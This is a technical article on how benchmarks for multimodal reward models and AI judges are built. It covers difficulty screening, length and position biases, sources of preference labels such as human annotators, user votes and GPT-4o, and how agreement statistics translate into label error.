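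The social bias questions have a more serious problem. A typical one asks whether the person in a photo is rich or poor. The chosen response is always "unclear", and the rejected one always makes an unfounded guess. A judge that always picks "unclear" would score 100%, and one that always picks a definite answer would score 0%. The actual scores ranged from 20.1% for Llava-1.5-13B to 94.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These scores measure how often each judge picks "unclear", but not whether it can distinguish an unfounded guess from a well-founded one. Testing that would require some photos that do show the answer.

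### Length and style

In the parking example, a judge can pick the right response just because it is longer. For their reasoning questions, Li and colleagues removed this cue by pairing only responses of similar length. If the responses have $l_1$ and $l_2$ words, they kept the pair only if

$$\frac{|l_1-l_2|}{\min(l_1,l_2)} < 0.1$$

A 100-word response can be paired with a 109-word response but not a 111-word one. This length limit left 1,204 candidate pairs, which human checks reduced to 318.

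The parking pair would fail this test because Response A has several sentences and Response B has one. Excluding such pairs is a real loss, since choosing between a long answer and a short one is common in practice, and either may be the correct one. If all the pairs have equal lengths, we can measure how well the judge does when length is no help, but not whether length misleads it.

Li and colleagues checked length balance across the whole benchmark and found that the differences in length between chosen and rejected responses are spread evenly around zero, so a judge that always picks the longer response should score about 50%. Length can still affect individual verdicts. A judge with a mild preference for longer responses will get some pairs right and others wrong because of it, and these effects offset each other in the overall score.

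The text benchmark RM-Bench keeps the style differences between responses and reports separate scores based on them. According to *BaseReward* (2025), the easy score covers pairs where style cues help to identify the better response, the normal score covers pairs with the same style, and the hard score covers pairs where the worse response has the more attractive style. A judge whose score drops sharply from easy to hard relies on style. This method takes more data than a length filter, but it measures the bias that the filter only hides.

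### Right and wrong answers

The ten samples that Yasunaga and colleagues drew per question also filter by difficulty. They dropped the question if all ten answers were correct or all ten were wrong. If the model is right with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance that the question survives is

$$1-p^{10}-(1-p)^{10}$$

The chance that ten independently sampled answers include both a right and a wrong one is 99.8% for a question the model gets right half the time, 40% for one it gets right 95% of the time, and under 10% for one it gets right 99% of the time. The filter removed 20% of the questions and left mostly those the model answered inconsistently.

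All six of these models later served as judges. If GPT-4o generated the samples for a question, it made a mistake on that question at least once and may repeat it when judging. Because the generators were chosen at random, this affects each judge on only about a sixth of these questions, so it probably doesn't distort the ranking much.

Experts then read the correct answers and threw out 40% of the remaining examples because the reasoning was flawed. Each surviving pair has one sound solution and one response with a wrong final answer. This makes the labels reliable, but it also lets a judge pick the right response by checking only the final answer.

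Hu and colleagues kept some of the cases that this procedure discards. In 324 of their 1,000 reasoning pairs, both responses end with the correct answer, but all three annotators found major errors in one response's reasoning. A judge has to read the steps to get these right. Among pairs of text-only responses, GPT-5 scored 75.9% on the 112 where only the reasoning was wrong and 80.3% on the 238 where the answer was wrong too. The difference is smaller than one might expect, and with so few pairs it could be due to chance.

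### Rankings instead of pairs

In the image part of MR2Bench, eight models answer each prompt and people rank the eight responses from best to worst. The models range from GPT-5 to LLaVA-7B, a small open model from 2023. Each prompt's ranking yields 28 pairs, for a total of 6,720 pairs across 240 prompts.

The main test uses four of the eight responses, drawn at random. The judge scores each one, and Yang and colleagues count the judge as correct if it gives the highest score to the response people ranked highest among the four. Random guessing gets 25%, so accuracy on this test can't be compared directly with pairwise accuracy. As a rough guide, a judge that has an independent 80% chance of preferring the best response to each of the other three would get 0.8³, or 51%.

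Picking the best of four responses, rather than the better of two, is closer to how developers use reward models to select among several responses. It also demands finer distinctions, because a model fails if it confuses the best response with the second-best. In a ranking of eight, two responses drawn at random are three places apart on average, while the best and second-best of four drawn at random are only 1.8 places apart.

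Another problem is that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both write responses in this set and judge them. If GPT-5 favours its own answers and people often rank those answers first, its accuracy will overstate how well it judges. GPT-5 scored 87.1% on this set, 14 points ahead of Claude, but was 14 points behind Claude on Multimodal RewardBench. This reversal is consistent with self-preference, but the different questions could equally explain it.

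The video part has 19 models, too many to rank directly, so people compared pairs and gave about 94,000 verdicts. Such verdicts can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Yang and colleagues combined the verdicts into a network of 57,998 links from winner to loser, then removed 22% of the links to eliminate all cycles. The 19 responses to each question form 171 pairs, of which an average of 91 still had a link. The ranking orders the remaining pairs through chains of comparisons, or arbitrarily where no chain connects the two responses.

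### Why developers remove easy pairs

Suppose one response is obviously worse in 90% of randomly drawn pairs, and two judges get all of these pairs right. On the other 10%, Judge X is right 70% of the time and Judge Y 50%, which is no better than guessing. Their overall scores are 97% and 95%. On 1,000 labelled pairs, they differ by only 20 correct verdicts, and most of the labelling money has gone to pairs that don't distinguish them. If all 1,000 pairs come from the difficult 10%, the same judges score 70% and 50%, a difference of 200 correct verdicts.

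VL-RewardBench shows this effect with real judges. On random pairs, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored above 95%, so they were less than 5 points apart. On the selected pairs they scored 57.6% and 67.2%.

Close pairs also matter most when a reward model is used to train a good model, since most of that model's responses are decent. It is hard to find these pairs before paying people to label them. The obvious method is to run several judges and keep the pairs that are difficult for them, but this puts those judges at a disadvantage in the test.

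### How screening penalises the judges that did it

Take three judges, each right 80% of the time, whose errors are independent. They screen 1,000 pairs, and the developers drop every pair on which all three agree:

| Judges that are right | Pairs | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 512 | No |
| Two | 384 | Yes |
| One | 96 | Yes |
| None | 8 | No |

This leaves 480 pairs, or 48%. Each judge was right on 800 of the original pairs, but 512 of those were removed, so each is right on 288 of the remaining 480, or 60%.

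Suppose a fourth judge is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the others. Its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the first three agreed, so it still scores 80%. The benchmark therefore gives it a 20-point lead, even though it is exactly as good as the others.

More generally, if a screening judge has accuracy $p$, and the panel is unanimously right on a share $u$ of pairs and unanimously wrong on a share $v$, its accuracy on the remaining pairs is

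$$\frac{p-u}{1-u-v}$$

Since $u$ and $v$ are the same for every judge on the panel, the judges' order doesn't change and the gaps between them grow. This kind of screening is therefore harmless for comparing those judges with each other, but the error comes in when they are compared with judges outside the panel.

Real judges often make the same mistakes, because they learn from similar data and find the same images hard to read. The effect on the scores depends on which judges share their errors. In each of these cases, all four judges are right on 80% of the original pairs:

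| Shared errors | Pairs left | Screening judges | Fourth judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% | 80% |
| Two of the screening judges always give the same verdict | 32% | 50% | 80% |
| The fourth judge always gives the same verdict as one screening judge | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| All four are always right on the same half of the pairs, and each is right 60% of the time on the rest, independently | 36% | 53% | 60% |

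Near-copies within the panel make the penalty worse because they reduce the effective number of judges. If the outsider resembles a panel member, it is penalised too. In the last case, where the pairs differ in how hard they are for everyone, screening mostly works as intended, and the unfair lead shrinks from 20 points to under 7.

### Screening in VL-RewardBench

Li and colleagues screened the general and hallucination pairs with four small models of about 7 billion parameters each: Qwen2-VL-7B and three versions of LLaVA (1.5, 1.6 and OneVision). Each model judged every pair three times, with the responses in random order, and its majority answer counted as its verdict. They kept only the pairs that all four models got wrong, which is much stricter than dropping unanimous cases. If judges' errors were independent, the screening models would score 0% on these pairs and every other judge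 would keep its usual accuracy.

The reasoning pairs did not go through this screening, so they offer a comparison:

| Judge | On the screening panel? | General | Hallucination | Reasoning (not screened) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Yes | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B-ov | No, but a close relative was | 32.2 | 20.1 | 57.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | No | 28.0 | 22.4 | 56.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | No | 35.6 | 41.1 | 59.0 |
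| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 |

Qwen2-VL-7B is right on 19.1% of the hallucination pairs that it got wrong during the screening, presumably because its verdicts vary from run to run. Phi-3.5-Vision does almost as badly, though it was not on the panel and comes from a different developer. If errors were independent, the screening would not have pushed its score below 50%. Li and colleagues expected that pairs that several small models get wrong would reveal weaknesses common to most models, and these scores largely support that expectation.

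However, InternVL2-8B is about the same size as Qwen2-VL-7B and scores more than twice as high on hallucination. This doesn't show that it is a much better judge of hallucinations, because the hallucination pairs were selected using Qwen2-VL-7B's mistakes but not InternVL2-8B's. Their scores differ by 22 points on the hallucination pairs but by 8 on the reasoning pairs, which were not screened.

The screening also affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Li and colleagues found that judges had error rates above 67% on whether an object is present and on recognising things in the image, compared with an average of 41.8% on reasoning. They infer that visual perception is the main bottleneck for judges. But they selected the perception pairs, unlike the reasoning pairs, because small judges fail on them. The perception pairs would therefore have higher error rates even if perception and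 reasoning were equally difficult for these models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the judge with the highest overall score, does better on hallucination than on reasoning.

Keeping only pairs that judges get "wrong" also selects for mislabelled pairs. If 3% of a pool of about 100,000 pairs, roughly the size Li and colleagues started from, were mislabelled, and all four judges correctly picked the better response in half of those, 1,500 mislabelled pairs would be counted as judge failures. The actual set of apparent failures had 3,785 pairs. Human checkers discarded three quarters of them because the label was wrong, both responses were wrong, or the comparison was unclear, so the benchmark would have been unreliable without that check.

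### Screening in Multimodal RewardBench 2

Hu and colleagues used a larger panel and a milder rule. Nine judges, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5, evaluated each pair in both orders, and the pair was dropped if at least 90% of the 18 verdicts (17 or more) were the same. They acknowledge that this filtering could introduce bias, but argue that the variety of judges and the high threshold limit the effect to nearly trivial pairs.

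The published comparison includes all nine panel judges. Gemini 3 Pro, which ranks first, was not on the panel. It beats the best panel member by 3.9 points on image generation, 1.1 on editing and 1.3 on mixed text and image. Nine independent judges that are each right 80% of the time would be unanimous on 13% of pairs, and each would score 76.9% on the rest, which is 3.1 points lower. A penalty of that size would be enough to explain Gemini 3 Pro's leads on editing and on mixed text and image.

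The real penalty is probably smaller because some panel members are weak. A judge that is often wrong prevents many unanimous verdicts, so fewer pairs are lost. Gemini 3 Pro leads by 9.3 points on reasoning, where no judges screened the pairs, so it is very likely a better judge of reasoning than the panel members. Its small leads on image editing and mixed output are not good evidence either way.

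The rule also drops pairs without checking whether the judges were right, because it ran before people labelled anything. If all nine judges preferred a glossy picture that ignored part of the instructions, the pair was removed along with the trivial ones. These shared mistakes are the most useful ones for developers to know about, since no combination of the nine judges would catch them. VL-RewardBench instead collects such cases, which requires much more human checking.

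After the screening, annotators compared about 5,900 pairs. The developers kept roughly half, and most of the pairs they removed were ones on which annotators disagreed or saw little difference. The final set therefore favors pairs on which models disagree but people agree. Hu and colleagues compare Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy of 75 to 80% with more than 90% for humans. Some of that gap comes from the selection, because on randomly drawn pairs people would agree with each other less often and model judges would probably agree with people more often.

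### Control sets, exclusions and breakdowns

The most informative remedy is an unfiltered control set, like the random pairs that Li and colleagues tested. Unlike a filtered set, it can show how often a judge errs on ordinary pairs. If a judge is right 95% of the time, 300 pairs are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points.

Developers can also label a sample of the pairs they dropped and combine the results:

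$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share kept} \times \text{accuracy on kept pairs} + \text{share dropped} \times \text{accuracy on dropped pairs}$$

In the example with three screening judges, each screening judge is right on 512 of the 520 dropped pairs (98.5%), and the fourth judge is right on 80% of those pairs. The weighted accuracy is 0.48 × 60% + 0.52 × 98.5% = 80% for each screening judge, and also 80% for the fourth. This correction works whatever errors the judges share, as long as the sample of dropped pairs is random and large enough.

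A simpler option is to leave the screening models out of the comparison. Little is lost if they are small, as in VL-RewardBench, because few readers need to know how well a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 judges. VL-RewardBench nevertheless lists Qwen2-VL-7B, with an overall score of 28.3%. In Multimodal RewardBench 2, exclusion would remove GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the judges readers most wanted to compare at the time. Other models from the same family, and any model that happens to share the panel's mistakes, would still be at a disadvantage.

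Hu and colleagues suggest that future versions could use newer judges for the screening. This would keep the benchmark difficult, but it would also shift the penalty to those judges. A model's score could drop from one version to the next only because it was now used for screening.

Reporting results separately for each kind of pair helps with all of these problems. Useful divisions include screened and unscreened pairs, same-model and different-model pairs, and pairs with and without a misleading style. In 297 pairs from the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, one response contains only text and the other also contains images, such as a sketch the model drew while working on the problem. GPT-5 picked the better response in 88.2% of these pairs when that response had images, but in only 38.9% when it was text-only. This gap isn't visible in its overall reasoning score of 70.2%. If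 the developers had included only pairs where the better response had images, GPT-5's strong bias toward images would have been mistaken for excellent judgment.

Scores on small strata are less reliable. Only 37 of the reasoning pairs come from V*, a dataset about finding small details in images. The largest Qwen3-VL model scored 30.6% on them, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Even the top of that range is below chance, but with 16 judges and dozens of strata, a few extreme results will occur by luck.

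## Where the preference labels come from

The preference label for each pair can come from trained annotators, ordinary users, a stronger model, or an answer key. Many projects mix these sources. Chen and colleagues pooled seven datasets for VL-MDR. Three of them (VLFeedback, RLAIF-V and SPA-VL) have labels from AI models, while people gave or checked most of the labels in the other four (VisionArena, WildVision, RLHF-V and MM-RLHF).

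| Source | Examples | Cost of one more label | Labels on separate aspects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained annotators | MM-RLHF, the human subsets of FRABench | A few minutes of paid work, often from several people | Yes, but each aspect costs extra |
| Users of a live system | WildVision, VisionArena | Almost nothing once the site is running | Rarely |
| A stronger model | VLFeedback, RLAIF-V, most of FRABench | One or more model calls | Yes |
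| An answer key or other automatic check | Maths and knowledge pairs in Multimodal RewardBench | Almost nothing if the answer is known | Correctness only |

### Trained annotators

MM-RLHF (2025) has about 120,000 human-labeled pairs. More than 50 annotators worked on it for two months, with support from eight researchers. They scored each response on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations. They also ranked the responses to each question and wrote down their reasons.

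Written reasons are expensive to collect, and most datasets don't include them. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a text dataset in which annotators had explained their preferences to test whether judges that agree with the annotators' choices also agree with their reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the same winner as the annotators, its critique failed to match theirs in 26.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A judge that picks one of two responses at random is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of a good reason. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because a valid reason that the annotators didn't mention is also counted as a mismatch.

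Human critiques also make automatic checking more reliable. Wang and colleagues marked 49 model-written critiques as correct or incorrect by hand, then asked other models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% right unaided and 92% when it could compare the main points with a human critique. GPT-5-mini went from 49% to 86%. With only 49 critiques these figures are rough, but the improvement is large. Much like a reference answer, a human critique only has to be written once, and a cheap model can then compare any number of critiques with it.

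Trained annotators usually follow written guidelines, so their labels reflect what the guideline writers care about. They also rate answers to questions they didn't ask, and may not know enough to judge those answers. In FRABench, three graduate students rated answers about medical images on their use of medical terminology, and a radiologist might have rated some of the answers differently.

### Votes from users

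Sites like the ones behind WildVision and VisionArena let a visitor upload an image and ask two anonymous models a question. The visitor then votes for one of the answers or declares a tie. WildVision has about 11,000 of these judgments and VisionArena about 30,000. The questions come from real users who, unlike hired annotators, know what they wanted to find out.

But the voter often can't tell whether the answer is right. A driver who asks about the parking sign may well vote for Response B because it is short and direct, and discover the mistake only after getting a ticket. The vote shows which response the driver preferred, but it isn't reliable evidence of which one read the sign correctly.

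Hong and colleagues tested model judges on 2,000 WildVision pairs. With ties excluded, GPT-4o agreed with 70.1% of the votes and Claude 3.5 with 67.3%. Each pair normally has a single vote, so we can't tell how many disagreements are the judge's mistakes and how many are votes another visitor would have cast differently.

Votes are better suited to ranking whole models, because individual whims average out over thousands of votes. GPT-4o's ranking of the models in WildVision had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the users' ranking. More votes do not average out a preference that most voters share, such as one for confident answers.

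### Labels from stronger models

For VLFeedback, GPT-4V scored the responses of a dozen vision-language models to about 80,000 instructions. It rated each response for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations. Human annotators later rated similar aspects for MM-RLHF.

RLAIF-V instead gives the labelling model an easier task. It splits each response into separate claims, turns the claims into yes-or-no questions about the image, and asks an open model to answer them. The response with fewer rejected claims is preferred. Even a model that isn't much stronger than the one in training can provide useful labels this way, but the claim count mostly measures hallucination, so a response that lists true but irrelevant details about the parking sign would score very well.

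Model labels are cheap and come in a consistent format, but a model also tends to repeat its mistakes. If a hundred annotators misread a blurry sign in different ways, their majority vote may still be right, whereas a model that misreads the sign will mostly give the same misreading each time it is asked.

### Answer keys and other automatic checks

If a question has a known answer, a program can compare each response with that answer and label the correct response as better. For code, the program can run tests. These labels don't depend on anyone's taste, but they cover only questions with checkable answers and measure only correctness.

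A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that this was very rare in text-only maths problems, where it is hard to get the right number by accident. Guessing correctly is easier on multiple-choice questions. If a model solves 60% of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, it gets 70% right on average, and about one in seven of its correct answers is a lucky guess. This may partly explain why the experts who checked Multimodal RewardBench found so many correct answers with flawed reasoning.

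### How Hong and colleagues labelled FRABench

FRABench uses human labels where they exist and model labels elsewhere. About half of its 60,400 response pairs come from public datasets, including roughly 18,100 from VLFeedback. For the rest, Hong and colleagues collected responses from models of varying quality and sometimes used the original human-made answer or image as one of the candidates.

FRABench's human labels come from ImageRewardDB, a dataset of generated images with human scores on three aspects. FRABench includes about 7,500 pairs from this dataset, so people provided at most 22,500 of the 325,000 labels (7%). GPT-4o provided the rest, including every training label for text about images, because the human labels cover only generated images.

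To label an aspect, GPT-4o reads its definition and both responses, writes feedback, and gives each response a whole number from 1 to 5. The higher score wins, and equal scores are a tie. GPT-4o also sees the image and the question for task-specific aspects of image questions, such as accuracy, but not for universal aspects of text, such as clarity. It would therefore rate the clarity of the two parking answers without knowing that one of them is wrong, which keeps correctness from influencing the clarity label.

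UFEval, the evaluator trained on these data, learns to write feedback as well as verdicts. GPT-4o wrote all the feedback in the training data. Where people had given the scores, Hong and colleagues showed those scores to GPT-4o and asked it to explain them in 50 to 100 words. In the mixed text-and-image tasks, GPT-4o combined with an image generator also produced some of the responses, so it sometimes graded its own text.

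### Balancing the order of the responses

A judge may favour whichever response comes first. If the first response wins most of the training pairs, a model trained on them can learn to pick the first one regardless of content. Where one position won more pairs than the other, Hong and colleagues swapped the responses in half of the surplus pairs and had the swapped pairs labelled again.

This makes the counts more even, but it doesn't correct the labels. Suppose that in 500 of 1,000 pairs the first response is better, and in the other 500 the second. GPT-4o labels the first group correctly but wrongly picks the first response in 100 pairs from the second group. The count is 600 to 400, so the developers swap 100 of the 600:

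| | First response wins | Second response wins | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 400 | 100 |
| After swapping and relabelling 100 pairs | about 533 | about 467 | about 100 |

About 17 of the swapped pairs had a wrong label, which becomes correct because the better response now comes first. Of the other 83, about 17 become wrong because the better response now comes second. Swapping reduces what a trained model can gain from always picking the first response, but a tenth of the labels are still wrong.

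GPT-4o's verdicts are sensitive to the order of the responses. When Hong and colleagues had it judge each pair twice, swapping the responses the second time, it gave the same result 85.2% of the time on image tasks in the training set and 83.0% on new image tasks. Roughly one label in six on these tasks might therefore have been different if the responses had been in the other order.

### The human subsets

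To compare the model labels with human ones, Hong and colleagues recruited three annotators with master's degrees, who labelled 6,900 samples from tasks UFEval was trained on and 6,000 from new tasks. For each aspect, the annotators scored both responses from 1 to 5 or marked the aspect as not applicable. One published example has final scores of 4.33 and 4.67, so the researchers apparently averaged the three annotators' scores.

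Agreement between each two annotators was as follows:

| Tasks | Annotators | Text | Image questions | Generated images | Mixed text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 1 and 2 | 79.0 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 95.7 |
| | 1 and 3 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 80.8 | 91.4 |
| | 2 and 3 | 91.6 | 95.3 | 92.7 | 95.6 |
| New | 1 and 2 | 80.3 | 95.0 | 76.1 | 84.7 |
| | 1 and 3 | 88.1 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 82.4 |
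| | 2 and 3 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 77.4 | 78.6 |

The paper doesn't define its agreement measure, and the figures look like plain percentages, not corrected for chance. Its text gives the average for annotators 2 and 3 on seen tasks as 90.8, but the four numbers in the table average 93.8.

Agreement this high is partly due to the choice of aspects. For example, few answers to questions about images contain any regional bias, so most pairs will be ties on that aspect and any sensible annotators will agree. On new image tasks, the first two annotators agree 95.0% of the time, but they agree with the third only about 80% of the time. The third annotator may have been careless or may have noticed more, and the figures aren't enough to tell which.

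### Testing UFEval on both kinds of label

If UFEval has partly learned to imitate GPT-4o, it should score higher on GPT-4o's test labels than on human ones. The paper's summary table for new tasks seems to show this clearly. On text, UFEval scores 81.7 to Claude 3.5's 74.6 on GPT-4o's labels, but 79.0 to Claude 3.5's 83.0 on human labels.

However, the paper also reports results for each aspect, and these do not fit the summary. I average the universal aspects in the last column here:

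| Task and judge | GPT-4o's labels | Human labels, summary table | Human labels, mean over aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, UFEval | 81.7 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| Text, Claude 3.5 | 74.6 | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| Image questions, UFEval | 90.4 | 80.9 | 83.0 |
| Image questions, Claude 3.5 | 85.8 | 76.5 | 80.4 |

The reversal on text disappears in the last column, where UFEval leads under both kinds of label. The 83.0 for Claude is probably an error, since it is nine points above the mean over aspects. The summary table's image column repeats the human results for a different set of aspects, the task-specific ones. The paper's text gives UFEval overall averages of 85% and 83% on the two kinds of label, but the plain means of the table's four tasks are 81% and 78%.

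The tasks that UFEval trained on offer better evidence. These are the results for task-specific aspects of image questions, which do match the detailed figures:

| Judge | GPT-4o's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| UFEval | 85.1 | 71.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 68.8 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o | – | 74.8 |

UFEval leads Qwen2-VL-72B by 16.3 points on GPT-4o's labels but by 4.1 on human labels. Claude is 9.2 points ahead of Qwen2-VL-72B on GPT-4o's labels and 2.6 points behind on human labels. Claude was not trained on FRABench, so a judge can apparently gain an advantage on GPT-4o's labels just because its verdicts resemble GPT-4o's.

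The human set is much smaller, apparently with about 40 labels for each aspect of each task. The 2.6-point gap could easily be chance, but a swing of nearly 12 points is unlikely to be. Ties may explain some of the larger swing, because two averages of three scores are equal less often than two whole numbers from 1 to 5. A judge that declares many ties may therefore lose more on the human labels.

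GPT-4o's agreement with people also varies by aspect. On image questions from the training tasks, it matched 97.5% of human labels on spelling, 70.5% on accuracy and 56.2% on object alignment (whether the objects mentioned in the text appear in the image). Object alignment is close to what most people mean by visual grounding, so GPT-4o's labels are weak on one of the aspects that matter most for image answers.

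### Why a copy of the labeller scores so well

Take pairs without ties, and suppose that GPT-4o picks the response people prefer in a share $a$ of them, and another judge does so in a share $b$. If their errors are independent, the judge matches GPT-4o when both are right or both are wrong:

$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

With $a = 0.8$, four judges would get these scores:

| Judge | Accuracy on human labels | Accuracy on GPT-4o's labels |
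|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of GPT-4o | 80% | 100% |
| Equally good, with independent errors | 80% | 68% |
| Better, with independent errors | 90% | 74% |
| Always agrees with people | 100% | 80% |

When the test labels come from GPT-4o, a judge that copies GPT-4o ranks first, 20 points ahead of the perfect judge. Training a judge on GPT-4o's labels makes it more like the copy.

UFEval matches 86.3% of GPT-4o's labels on new aspects of image questions. GPT-4o, presumably run a second time, matches its own labels about 90% of the time on average. UFEval may therefore have only a few more points to gain by imitating GPT-4o better, although it still disagreed with people on 19% of labels.

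### What the scale of model labels is good for

A well-funded project could pay people to label this much data, despite the usual claim that it is impossible. With 325,000 labels and three annotators each spending a minute on every label, the work would take 16,250 hours, or about eight years full-time for one person. That is roughly equal to MM-RLHF's 50 annotators working for two months. Most research groups can't afford this, and they would have to pay again for every new set of aspects.

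The reply is convincing for training data. Training can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are not too systematic, and a later test on human labels can show whether it worked. In such tests by Hong and colleagues, UFEval agreed with 68.6% of WildVision votes, excluding ties, compared with 40.6% for the same model before training. On the human labels of MLLM-as-a-Judge, agreement rose from 44.6% to 67.0%. Some of this gain probably comes from more stable verdicts. On the image tasks from the training set, the untrained model kept its verdict only 27.4% of the time when the order of the responses was swapped.

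In the same tests, UFEval's accuracy on the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench fell from 62.8% to 57.7% after training, even though GPT-4o itself scored 81.4%. A developer who tested UFEval only against more of GPT-4o's labels could have missed this drop, because accuracy on those labels improved nearly everywhere.

A final test needs far fewer labels, and no later check will catch errors in them. For a judge that scores 85%, the margin of error is about half a percentage point with 24,400 GPT-4o labels and about one point with 6,000 human labels. The larger set reduces random error by half a point, while UFEval's score in the table above changed by 13.6 points when human labels replaced GPT-4o's. Scale matters more for results on single aspects, where 40 human labels leave a margin of about 12 points. Even there, having people label fewer aspects would be better than reporting precise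 scores for agreement with GPT-4o.

Developers can also combine the two sources. They score the judge on a large set of model labels, then correct the result with a random subset that has both kinds:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \text{model-label accuracy on the large set} + (\text{human-label accuracy} - \text{model-label accuracy})\text{ on the subset}$$

Suppose a judge scores 85% against model labels on the large set. On the subset that also has human labels, it scores 86% against the model labels and 72% against the human labels. The corrected estimate is then 85 + (72 − 86) = 71%. The correction helps more when the two kinds of label agree more often. At 95% agreement, it reaches the same precision as human labels alone with about a quarter as many of them. At 75% agreement, which is about GPT-4o's rate on the task-specific aspects of image questions, the correction is so noisy that the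 human labels alone would work just as well.

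## How labels are checked and how much error they leave

Wrong labels distort a judge's score. To limit this, developers usually have several people label each pair and report how often the labelers agree. Labelers can agree on a wrong label, but under certain assumptions we can estimate how often the labels are correct from how often the labelers agree.

### The checking routine

Careful teams write guidelines, test them on a small batch, and revise them where the labellers disagree. Several people then label each item independently, the team combines their answers using a fixed rule, and someone may review the result.

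The pilot rounds for Yasunaga and colleagues' Multimodal RewardBench show why the calibration step matters. Some annotators marked responses as wrong over details nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Under the revised guidelines, annotators marked responses as wrong only for major errors or major omissions, so "this is a photo of a person" now fails as a detailed caption. Unanimous agreement on whether a response was correct rose from 61% to 75%.

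Part of that rise comes from the new guidelines, under which a response with a small mistake can count as correct. A judge that rejects such a response for that mistake may therefore lose a point.

The rules for combining answers also differ:

| Labels | What people provide | How the developers combine it | What they drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, comparisons | A, B or tie, from three experts | Majority vote | Three-way splits and majority ties |
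| Multimodal RewardBench 2, generation tasks | A 7-point rating, from three annotators | Majority vote | Ratings more than 4 points apart, averages between 3 and 4, majority ties |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, reasoning | Whether the reasoning has major errors, from three annotators | Unanimity | Responses on which they differ |
| VL-RewardBench | Corrections to existing or drafted labels, from three of the authors | Two more authors review the result and settle conflicts by discussion | Wrong or ambiguous pairs, and most pairs that differ only in style |

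Small details in these rules affect which pairs are kept. Hu and colleagues drop pairs with average ratings between 3 and 4 because those averages are close to the middle of the scale. If the scale runs from 1 to 7, the middle is 4, so the rule covers only averages on the lower side. It drops a pair rated 3, 3 and 5, which averages 3.67, but keeps a pair rated 5, 5 and 3, which averages 4.33 and is just as close to the middle.

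Some projects give labellers a model's judgment to start from. For the reasoning pairs in VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o drafted each label with its reasons before people checked it, and Li and colleagues later tested GPT-4o as a judge on the same pairs. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar process for training data, in which reward models rank the responses before people do. This saves time, but a reviewer who reads a plausible argument first may accept a mistake they would not have made alone. In VL-RewardBench, this risk is mostly limited to pairs with two correct answers, where reviewers had to decide which reasoning was more complete, because they had an answer key for the other pairs.

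### Cohen's kappa

Two people who label at random will still agree on many pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that we would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose two labellers each choose A half the time and agree on 86 of 100 pairs. By chance, both would choose A on 25% of pairs and both would choose B on another 25%, so $p_e$ is 0.5. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

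If both labellers choose A on 90% of pairs, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the same 86% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.22. This matters for aspects such as regional bias, where nearly every pair is a tie.

Kappa also helps compare agreement between tasks with different numbers of options. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators agreed 77.3% of the time when they passed or failed a single generated video, but only 54.7% when they compared two. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers, was 0.49 for pass or fail and 0.35 for comparisons. These figures imply chance agreement of about 55% and 30% respectively, and a rate as low as 30% requires at least four possible answers. Part of the 23-point gap therefore comes from the larger number of options in the comparison task. The remaining gap fits the paper's explanation that people struggle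 to compare videos of similar quality.

VL-RewardBench measured kappa between pairs of annotators on 100 samples. The average was 0.70, with a range of 0.56 to 0.90. If both verdicts were equally common, the average would mean that two annotators agreed on 85% of samples, and the range would run from 78% to 95%. With only 100 samples, a kappa of 0.70 has a margin of error of about ±0.14.

### From agreement to error

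Suppose every pair has a true answer, each labeller is wrong with probability $e$, and their errors are independent. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p_o = (1-e)^2+e^2$$

For the example with 86% agreement, this gives $e$ = 7.6%. A majority of three such labellers is wrong only when at least two of them are:

$$3e^2(1-e)+e^3 = 1.6\%$$

By the same reasoning, three labellers who all agree on 61% of yes-or-no questions are each wrong 15% of the time, and their majority vote is wrong 6.4% of the time. If they all agree on 75%, the majority vote is wrong 2.4% of the time. If the errors were independent, the revised guidelines for Multimodal RewardBench would thus have removed more than half of the label errors.

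They probably aren't. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that in preference data the noise depends on the item, with complex or ambiguous prompts drawing more disagreement. Suppose nobody makes a mistake on 70% of pairs, and on the other 30% each labeller is wrong 37% of the time. Two labellers still agree on 86% of pairs overall, so their agreement looks exactly as before:

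| | Errors spread evenly | Errors only on the hard 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers agree | 86% | 86% |
| One labeller is wrong | 7.6% | 11% |
| Majority of three is wrong | 1.6% | 9.3% |

In the second case, adding two more labellers hardly helps, because all three struggle with the same pairs. If the parking sign is so blurry that everyone reads "Saturday" as "Sunday", the labellers will agree on the wrong label, and no agreement statistic will show the error.

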